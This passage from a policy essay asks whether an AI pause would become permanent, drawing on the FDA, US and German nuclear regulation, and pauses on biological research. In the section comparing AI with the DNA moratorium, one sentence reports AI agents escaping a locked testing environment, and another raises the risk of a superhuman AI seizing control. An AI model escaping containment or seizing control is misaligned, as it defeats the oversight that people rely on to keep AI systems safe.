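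A 1992 law went further, letting the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review targets. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan (2021) cites research that found that the law brought large gains to patients with little loss of safety. Mulligan also attributes some of the later loosening to Peltzman's study, which several presidents' economic reports cited. After a change of law and leadership in 2017, average monthly approvals of generic drugs rose from 54 to 73.

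The FDA loosened its requirements most quickly during COVID-19. In a declared emergency, it can authorize a product before full approval if the evidence suggests that the product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Mulligan judges that faster vaccine approval had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. Thousands of people were dying every day and the country was waiting for a particular product, so the FDA faced about as much blame for delay as a regulator can.

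An emergency involving AI would often lead governments to tighten rules rather than loosen them, because AI would be the cause of the harm. A war or a pandemic in which governments badly wanted better AI would be closer to the COVID case. Emergency authorization also didn't change the standard for full approval, which still requires companies to prove that a drug works. The 1962 law behind that standard has lasted for more than sixty years, though the FDA now applies it faster and, in emergencies, much more leniently.

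### Groups that gain from the restriction

Some people would want to keep a restriction for reasons unrelated to safety. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic account of this in 1983, with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from the ban.

In AI, the leading companies are the obvious candidates for the bootleggers. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinationals as regulation raised its costs and risks. Firms already on the market also gain when approvals for their rivals are slow. An FDA analysis that Mulligan cites found that a generic drug sold for only 6% less than the brand-name version when it had one approved maker, and 48% less when it had two. When approvals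 sped up in 2017, the head of Teva, the company with the most generic approvals, warned that competition would cut its profits, but the approvals still went ahead.

An AI company that gains from a costly licence still wants to receive one. If the regulator refuses everybody, even the largest company has nothing new to sell. Incumbents are therefore more likely to defend a strict licensing regime than a complete freeze. The exception would be a halt that covered only new models, which would protect incumbents' existing products and spare them the cost of building better ones.

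Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have a more lasting reason to support a freeze than people who worry about safety. A safety breakthrough would remove the original case for the pause, but it would not reassure a translator or an accountant. It might alarm them more, since employers would be quicker to give work to an AI they could trust.

### Preference for the existing state of affairs

People also tend to stay with whatever arrangement they already have. In a 1988 study, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how they would invest an inheritance. An option became more popular when the question described the money as already invested that way. For the same reason, a legislature may lean towards keeping a ban, even one it would never have passed. Lawmakers might also fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities when development resumed.

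This bias currently works against anyone who wants a pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* puts the burden of proof on supporters of a moratorium, since society doesn't pause most new technologies. That argument would lose much of its force once a moratorium became law, because developers would then be the ones seeking change.

Hassett's proposal shows how strong the existing arrangement still is. An early draft of the president's order gave the government up to 90 days to review advanced models before release. The White House dropped its plans to sign it in May over concerns that it would hold back American companies. The order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

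## Did regulation halt nuclear power in the United States?

Critics who expect AI rules to become permanent cite nuclear power more than any other precedent. Barnett uses American reactor licensing as his example of a de facto ban, and Andreessen blames the Precautionary Principle for keeping nuclear power small. Regulation did make American reactors slower and much more expensive to build. But utilities also stopped ordering them because demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. And since 2024, Congress and the president have been loosening the rules.

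### From boom to standstill

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, the peak year. Orders then collapsed, and the last of that era came in 1978. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

Two events in those years get most of the blame. In 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) traces the accident to a series of minor equipment failures, which poorly trained and poorly informed operators made worse by shutting off their most important safety system. Nobody began building another American power reactor until 2009.

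The decline of nuclear power in the United States had started before the Three Mile Island accident. About 40% of the reactor cancellations came before it, according to *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016).

The halt also applied only to new projects. Utilities finished more than 40 reactors during the 1980s, and the NRC licensed them to operate. Capacity reached about 100 gigawatts in 1990 and has stayed close to that since, which is the flat line Barnett cites. Output still rose by about a third because operators learned to keep the plants running for more of the year.

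Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to open of those begun after Three Mile Island. Their owners first expected to pay $14 billion, but by the time both were running in 2024, they had cost about $35 billion and were roughly seven years late. The owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned a similar pair in 2017 after spending $9 billion, according to *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020).

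### How the rules could keep tightening

Barnett wrote that regulators could ratchet up restrictions on nuclear power "without an obvious limit". One reason is the way they think about radiation. Under the linear no-threshold model, the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is:

extra risk = k × dose

A common estimate of k is about 5% per sievert, or one in two million per millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem, so if a million people each had one, the model would predict five extra deaths from cancer. Halving the dose would halve the predicted deaths. Under this model, no dose above zero is completely safe, so reducing the dose always has some benefit.

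The prediction is hard to check at this level because, below a few hundred millirem, researchers struggle to separate cancers caused by radiation from other cancers (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). Guerra and Khlaaf defend the model as the consensus of the main international radiation bodies, which have examined the alternatives and found too little human evidence for them.

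The NRC based a legal duty on the model. Operators must stay under fixed limits of 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers, and must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A consultant interviewed for *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) called ALARA a "moving target". As equipment for cutting doses gets better or cheaper, a lower dose becomes reasonably achievable, so a plant that satisfied an inspector last year might not do so this year. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the principle allows trade-offs against cost, and that people wrongly take it to mean the lowest possible dose at any price. He is right about the text, but how strict the rule is in practice then depends on how an inspector interprets "reasonably".

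But ALARA is probably not the main reason reactors became so expensive. It concerns radiation doses, while many of the most expensive changes of the 1970s were meant to prevent accidents. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) describes how regulators imagined a way a plant could fail, such as a fire, an earthquake or a burst pipe, and required several layers of protection against it. When somebody thought of another way, they added more. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. An industry group estimated that the changes of the 1970s had doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work.

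Many of the new rules applied to plants that were already half built. Crews tore out finished work and redid it, which disrupted the schedule for other crews. Contractors could not quote a fixed price for a design that might change, so they worked for their costs plus a fee and had little reason to economize. At Diablo Canyon in California, when a pipe was in the way of another part, the crew had to tag the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing before moving anything. This took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times. The problem recurred with the next generation of reactors in 2009, when Westinghouse had to redesign the building around its AP1000 reactor to withstand an aircraft strike, seven years after applying for approval of the design. Observers have blamed that change for some of the delays at Vogtle and V.C. Summer.

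Some of the tightening was overdue. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault. Experts had thought a meltdown extremely unlikely, but Three Mile Island had one after relatively few years of reactor operation. So part of the increase in cost came from finding out what a safe plant needed. Nobody yet knows what a safe frontier model needs, so an AI regulator would probably also have to change its rules while companies were building.

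### What the cost studies found

Economists usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs had risen fast in the United States and much more slowly in many of the other countries, and had fallen in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, which suggests that something about the United States caused the rapid rise there.

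Koomey and colleagues rejected this conclusion. They pointed out that costs in the modern era had risen in every country in the study except South Korea, where the figures came from the national utility and no outsider had audited them. They also thought the French figures were too low, because the official source left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Adding that sum and all the interest would raise the French total from €73 billion to €106 billion. And they objected to leaving out interest, since slow construction is one of the main reasons reactors are expensive.

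The critics' complaint that nobody could check the data is weaker now, because the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, offers the data set for download. The rest of their criticism is sound, but even on their reading, costs differed between countries and rose unusually fast in the United States. Their objection about interest may even support those who blame regulation, since much of the cost added by a rule that delays a plant by five years is interest.

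Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why American nuclear plants became more expensive. Across 107 plants, they found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. To check whether this was because companies kept changing their designs, they also looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most. Costs rose within all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

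They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 parts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. The reactor itself had hardly changed, but builders were paying many more professionals to plan, check and document the work. The people who kept the cost database gave several reasons, including the spread of safety rules, owners' reactions to those rules, repeated work and low morale, but did not say how much each had contributed.

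Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. That cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. The rest came from redesigns and from crews working more slowly, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

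IFP cites this result as showing that regulation caused at least 30% of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. That goes further than the evidence, because the figure is for one building over a longer period, and that building's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's cost. But 30% could also be too low. Eash-Gates and colleagues admit that they could not separate safety from the other reasons for the redesigns. Their comparison also starts in 1976, when much of the tightening of regulation had already happened. A 1980 study that IFP also cites found that new regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s had raised the cost of a plant by 176%.

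*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compared two model plants based on American experience in 1987. The well-run plant cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months to build, while the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. In the model, design and management teams caused 41% of the extra cost, construction subcontractors 26%, the regulator 22% and equipment suppliers 11%. These shares depend on assumptions about how competent each group was. Because both plants had to meet the rules of 1987, the comparison leaves out whatever those rules added to the cost of both. It does show that a good builder could do far better than a typical one under the same regulator. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, which was under construction when Three Mile Island melted down, took only six years to build.

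Together, the studies support a moderate version of the critics' claim. Regulation was probably the largest cause of rising costs until the late 1970s, and it made bad management more expensive afterwards. No study shows that regulation alone would have stopped construction.

### Other reasons to stop building

Utilities had planned their reactors expecting electricity use to double about every ten years. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell from around 7% a year to 2% or 3%. At 2.5%, a utility needs only 28% more capacity after ten years. Many of the reactors on order were therefore not needed, and utilities also cancelled coal plants in the same years.

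Interest rates also rose, and the Federal Reserve pushed short-term rates close to 20% in 1980 and 1981. High rates hurt nuclear power more than its rivals because most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant. They also made every delay more expensive. Suppose a utility spends $5 billion evenly over the construction period. At 3% interest, taking twelve years instead of five raises the total from about $5.3 billion to $5.9 billion. At 10%, it raises the total from $6.1 billion to $8.9 billion. Regulation and interest rates together caused the extra $2.8 billion, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one of them.

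Licensing was not the only obstacle to new reactors, and the best evidence for this comes from the 2010s. Between 2015 and 2018, the NRC licensed new reactors at six sites, including Fermi in Michigan and Turkey Point in Florida, but the utilities built none of them. Natural gas had become very cheap after 2008 as drillers learned to extract it from shale, and a licence was useless to a company that expected to lose money on the plant. Gas and renewable power were also pushing existing nuclear plants towards early closure, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. Decades of rules had helped to make the plants expensive, so regulation still played a part, but the NRC was not enforcing a ban on new reactors.

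Poor management also raised construction costs. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews placed concrete at one-eighth to one-thirteenth of the rate assumed in industry guidelines. Even the Cato Institute, which usually blames regulators first, attributes the recent overruns in the United States, France and Finland to a mix of heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement. It calculates that new reactors at those prices could not compete even with a carbon tax on fossil fuels.

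### South Korea and France

Other countries with nuclear regulators kept building. South Korea imported proven foreign designs and skipped the experimental stage. One company, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, designs, builds, owns and runs all the plants, so it can apply what it learns from one plant to the next. American utilities each ordered their own plants, often from different combinations of suppliers. Korea's figures may be misleading even apart from the missing audit. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, so some of the savings may have come from skipping checks that American builders had to pay for.

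France had few fossil fuels, and after the oil shock its state-owned utility ordered reactors in large batches of the same design. The utility could borrow with government backing and did not have to worry about a competitor with cheap gas. France came to get around 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Costs still rose, though Lovering's and Koomey's teams disagree about how much. When France resumed building after a break of some years, it had the same trouble as the Americans. The reactor at Flamanville started up in 2024, twelve years late, partly because new requirements were introduced while factories were already making the large components.

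A country can therefore have both a safety regulator and a large nuclear industry, at least where the state wants the plants and pays for them. The same rules can be enough to end construction where private companies have to justify each plant to investors, as in the United States. AI companies also depend on private investors, so the American case is the relevant one in this respect.

### The halt begins to lift

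The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2 in 2024, cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay the NRC. It also required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power or its benefits to society. This addressed the problem of unequal blame by making the benefits of approval part of the regulator's job.

In May 2025 President Trump went much further with a set of executive orders. He gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor, told it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. The Department of Energy then started a pilot programme that lets companies build and run test reactors without an NRC licence.

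Closed plants are coming back too. In 2025 the NRC cleared the way for the Palisades plant in Michigan to resume operating, three years after it shut down. Constellation plans to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell the power to Microsoft. That reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money, not because the NRC objected to it.

New reactors are also getting permits. In September 2026 the NRC let the Tennessee Valley Authority build a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River, after a review that took 14 months, four fewer than planned (NRC, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). In November it approved four smaller reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, its third permit of the year for an advanced reactor. But Dow has not decided whether to build them, and both projects need a separate licence before they can operate (World Nuclear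 News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). If both go ahead, they will add about 620 megawatts, or 0.6% of existing American nuclear capacity.

In July 2026 the NRC even proposed to drop ALARA, the principle that seemed to have no limit, while keeping the maximum doses for workers and the public. Operators would have to take more precautions as doses approached those maximums. The proposal would also raise the limit on radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. In late August the NRC was still preparing to make the change, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

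Regulation that has tightened can be loosened again, but thirty years passed between Three Mile Island and the next construction start, and another fifteen before Congress passed the ADVANCE Act. Whether this was an indefinite pause in Barnett's sense depends on how many reactors utilities would have built without the rules. Because demand grew slowly and gas was cheap, they might have built a few dozen or almost none. The freeze was not permanent, because the government has now reversed its policy, though the reactors permitted in 2026 have not yet produced any electricity.

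### Is AI weakening nuclear safety?

AI is one of the main reasons for the reversal, since data centers need a lot of electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, think this is dangerous. AI companies want another 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. They argue that the government is trying to close this gap by discarding safety standards without tested replacements.

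Guerra and Khlaaf also object to outside influence over the NRC's rules. A February 2025 order let the White House budget office oversee rule-making at agencies that had been independent, including the NRC. The May orders then told the NRC to consult the Departments of Energy and Defense on radiation limits. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that either department has the expertise, and both departments have reasons to want AI built quickly. They warn that an accident could permanently destroy public trust in nuclear power.

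The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that the agency is lowering its standards and says it is only removing ambiguity. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, agreed in McDermott's report that clearer rules could help without harming the public, but she had expected the agency to define "reasonable" rather than drop the principle. Kathryn Higley, who heads the national council on radiation protection, pointed out that the American limit for workers is 5,000 millirem a year, while the international recommendation is 2,000 on average. The gap mattered little while ALARA kept actual doses far below both, but it would matter more without ALARA.

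Guerra and Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger than their point about speed. A 14-month review could be thorough if the agency has enough staff, but it is hard to trust a safety finding from an agency that has been told what to find and when. A rushed approval could also lead to a lasting freeze if it resulted in an accident. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it was followed by thirty years without a new reactor start.

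### How far the comparison with AI holds

The nuclear case shows that a licensing regime can help to stop an industry for decades without anyone voting for a ban. This happened partly because regulators kept learning about new dangers and changing the rules for projects already under way, and partly because for a long time no law required them to count the benefits they were delaying. The same could happen with AI. For example, a company halfway through an expensive training run might learn that its model must now pass a test that did not exist when the run began.

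The comparison between nuclear power and AI is much weaker on the demand side. Electricity from a coal or gas plant runs a refrigerator just as well as electricity from a reactor, so few customers noticed when reactor construction stopped. Burning coal and gas instead caused more air pollution and carbon emissions, but customers weren't billed for that harm. The only substitute for an AI that could do most intellectual work is the people who do that work now, at much higher cost.

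A freeze that covered only new models would be closer to what happened with nuclear power. Existing models would stay in use, as coal plants did, and customers might be content with them for years. But they would give up improvements in what AI can do, whereas a new reactor only offered more of the electricity people already had.

AI could also be far more profitable than nuclear power. A regulated American utility typically earns around 10% on the money its shareholders put into a plant, whether it runs on gas or uranium, so utilities had little reason to fight for reactors. Barnett himself thinks that a country that developed advanced AI while others held back might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. If he is even roughly right, companies and governments would push against an AI freeze far harder than anyone pushed against the nuclear one. Events since 2024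 also suggest that demand can weaken a freeze, since the federal government began seriously loosening its nuclear rules once it badly wanted more electricity.

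## Which pauses on biological research ended, and which did not?

Biologists and governments have declared several pauses on research, some of which have ended. Scientists lifted their moratorium on recombinant DNA within a year. The US government ended a pause on dangerous pathogen experiments after three years, then brought in stricter limits. Bans on cloning people and on editing the genes of future children remain in force across much of the world.

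### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. By 1973 scientists could put a foreign gene into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some researchers worried that a colleague might put genes from a cancer virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The National Academy of Sciences asked a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg what to do. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a federal advisory committee to draft guidelines, and an international meeting.

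In July 1974, Berg's committee published its appeal asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses. Other work in molecular biology continued. No law backed the appeal, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied.

The moratorium was to last until the meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they had to decide whether to lift the moratorium and on what conditions. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules.

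The rules matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. Physical containment ranged from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out a few experiments for the time being, but most of the work could resume after a pause of about seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these recommendations, and laboratories had to follow them to keep their federal grants.

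Local politicians then imposed a second halt. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, asked for a three-month stop to the riskier experiments, and later extended it by three months. Barnett fears an AI pause would begin this way. But the council had appointed a panel of residents to study the question. The panel recommended letting the research proceed with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

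The national rules became looser as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then carried out an experiment that Berg's committee had wanted to postpone. They inserted DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

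The guidelines have far outlasted the moratorium and are still in force half a century later, but they have not stopped genetic engineering from becoming routine. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams caused alarm by making versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while scientists and officials discussed it, but the halt lasted a year.

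The White House imposed a broader pause in October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories. The pause stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The government asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent work on public health or national security. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

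The funding pause on gain-of-function research would end when the government adopted a new policy on it. Officials hoped to finish in under a year, allowing six months for expert advice and three months to write the policy. Their advisory board took until May 2016 to report. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, but each agency then had to set up its own review process. Only the Department of Health and Human Services did, and it took another eleven months. The pause ended after 38 months, when NIH resumed funding on 19 December 2017 (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

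In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett classed the pause on gain-of-function research as quickly lifted. That was generous even then, and the restrictions have since returned. COVID-19 drew new attention to this research because some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory. In December 2024, the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely cause of the pandemic, while the minority thought a natural origin was also plausible.

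President Trump issued an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025, while that dispute continued. The order led NIH to end or suspend funding for work the agency considered dangerous. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among more than 40 suspended awards. NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

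The White House was supposed to produce a replacement policy within 120 days, but it took 441. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is reasonably likely to make a pathogen more dangerous and could seriously harm society. The ban has no expiry date and no criteria for lifting it, although the White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. Agencies may still fund experiments that only might fall into this category, once an independent body has reviewed them.

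Projects already suspended have to wait until the review body exists and agencies have issued their instructions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) allowed 90 days to set up the body and 120 days to issue the instructions, so the later deadline was 17 November. The projects were still on hold in mid-November, eighteen months after Trump's order, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes.

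Microbiologists object that the definitions are too broad. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that could prevent or treat disease. The ban covers only federal money, so it falls far short of a worldwide freeze. Private companies do a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to one estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. But a government working group is now considering how to restrict private work too.

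All three pathogen halts overran badly. The 60-day halt lasted about six times as long as planned, and the 2014 pause more than three times as long. The 2025 suspension has already lasted more than four times the 120 days allowed for writing the new policy. Extending them required no vote. If a six-month AI pause depended on officials writing a new policy and overran by the same proportion, it would last between eighteen months and three years. That would seriously harm developers, but it would be much shorter than the ten-year delay in Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause.

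### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off. His bioethics commission recommended a law against creating a child by cloning that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to reconsider the question.

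The United States still has no federal law against human reproductive cloning. Nearly everyone opposed cloning babies, but Congress never passed a ban because some members also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research and others refused. Several states ban reproductive cloning, and the FDA maintains that anyone attempting it would need the agency's permission.

Other governments passed bans with no expiry date. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001 but still let scientists clone embryos for research under licence. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it was not binding, partly because countries disagreed about cloning embryos for research.

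The safety case for these bans is still strong. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals have died before or soon after birth. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method, after using dozens of embryos to get two healthy animals. Better techniques might solve this problem, but they would not satisfy people who think cloning treats a child as a product, or that it is wrong to choose a child's whole genome in advance.

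Hardly anyone is pressing for change either. Most infertile couples can try IVF or use donated eggs or sperm, and no large industry wants to sell cloning. Human cloning might be very rare even if it were legal, so it is hard to tell whether the bans have delayed it enough to count as an indefinite pause in Barnett's sense.

### Heritable editing of human embryos

If a doctor edits the genes of an embryo that becomes a child, the child can pass the changes on to later generations. Germany banned such editing in 1990, and a European convention did the same in 1997. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical only after 2012. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that a proposed use was appropriate. That month, Congress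 also began barring the FDA, through a yearly budget provision, from considering applications to try it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the gene CCR5, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. The edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later amended its criminal code to cover such experiments.

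In *Nature* in March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg and one of CRISPR's inventors, Emmanuelle Charpentier, called on countries to forbid all births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, joined international discussions and judged that its citizens broadly agreed. The signatories said they did not mean the moratorium to be a permanent ban.

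Governments never adopted that plan. If they had done so when it was proposed, the five-year moratorium would have ended in 2024. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a new moratorium, this time for ten years. These companies mostly develop treatments for people already born, so they gain little from heritable editing and could suffer from another scandal. A few American start-ups do want to develop heritable editing, and they may eventually provide the commercial pressure that cloning never had.

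Britain has made one exception to its ban on heritable genetic changes. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, carry a few genes of their own, and faults in them can cause fatal diseases. Doctors can replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with healthy ones from a donor, and her daughters will pass the donor's mitochondria to their own children. After years of safety reviews and public consultation, Parliament voted in 2015 to allow the procedure under licence. By July 2025 doctors had reported eight births. Moral objections remained, but Parliament overrode them for a small group of families who had few other ways to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents.

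### Why the DNA moratorium ended, and how AI compares

Asilomar brought together a large share of the people who could do the experiments. They had stopped their own work, so they had a strong reason to find acceptable terms for resuming it. The organisers left germ warfare and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. This kept the discussion to laboratory accidents, which containment could prevent, though critics have called it too narrow. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, but they employ thousands of people and compete across borders. They would also struggle to keep the discussion narrow, because AI raises questions about jobs and military power as well as accidents.

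Biologists had handled dangerous microbes for decades, so they could replace the moratorium with containment rules almost at once. AI developers only partly share this advantage. Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its 2023 policy on those of biology laboratories, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a locked testing environment, and AI developers have no equivalent of a weakened bacterium that is certain to die outside the laboratory.

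Commercial demand for AI is much stronger than it was for recombinant DNA. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Genentech, founded in 1976 to use the method, helped bring human insulin made by bacteria to market in 1982. Nobody had a comparable financial interest in cloning people. Pathogen research depends heavily on government grants, so a president could stop much of it with one order, whereas private investors pay for most frontier AI.

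Most people who want an AI pause give safety as their main concern, which evidence could in principle resolve. But the 2025 statement on superintelligence also requires strong public buy-in, as the 2015 summit on gene editing required broad consensus. Nobody has said how to tell when a society has either. A pause that required only proof of safety would be easier to end than one that also required such agreement.

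Pathogen research may be the closest comparison for AI's most serious risks. NIH scientists were able to test one of the main fears about recombinant DNA on mice in a sealed laboratory. Nobody can safely release an enhanced flu virus to see whether it causes a pandemic, or give a superhuman AI the chance to seize control to see whether it does. Regulators have to judge from smaller experiments, and a serious accident, or even a suspected one, could lead them to reimpose a pause they had lifted.

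## How have long-standing bans on technologies in use been reversed?

Governments have reversed some restrictions on technologies already in use after about five years, but others have lasted for decades. Companies lose plants and customers lose products under these restrictions, so governments might be expected to lift them sooner than the research pauses, which stopped experiments whose benefits nobody had seen yet. Japan was restarting reactors within about four and a half years of the Fukushima accident, and the European Union resumed approving genetically modified crops after about five. Belgium took 22 years to repeal its nuclear phase-out, the United States has only begun to repeal a 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land, and Germany has not reversed its nuclear phase-out. Even after a reversal, much of the industry usually stayed closed.

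### Germany's three-month moratorium

On 14 March 2011, three days after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a law that had extended the lives of Germany's reactors. The suspension was to last three months. The next day the government ordered the seven oldest reactors shut down for the same period. An eighth, at Krümmel, was already offline, and none of the eight restarted.

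On 30 June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to give up nuclear power. The law permanently closed those eight reactors and set closing dates between 2015 and 2022 for the other nine.

Barnett uses Germany's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima as his example of a temporary halt that became entrenched, but he omits the earlier plan to close the reactors. In June 2001 a previous government signed a phase-out agreement with the operators. The agreement ruled out new plants and gave each existing reactor a quota of electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. Merkel's government later extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. That extension had been in force for three months when the Fukushima accident happened, so the 2011 law mostly returned Germany to its earlier timetable.

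The German case therefore suggests that a temporary halt can easily become permanent if a large movement already wants to abolish the technology and has won once before, which is a narrower claim than the one critics draw from it. The AI equivalent would be a pause in a country whose previous government had already agreed to phase AI out.

Neither lawsuits nor the loss of Russian gas reversed Germany's nuclear phase-out. The operators sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion, but they did not get permission to restart their reactors. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut off most of Germany's gas, Chancellor Olaf Scholz kept the last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, running for three and a half months past their closing date. They shut down on 15 April 2023, twelve years and one month after the three-month moratorium began.

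Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the reactor closures after Fukushima cost German society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and the added air pollution killed people.

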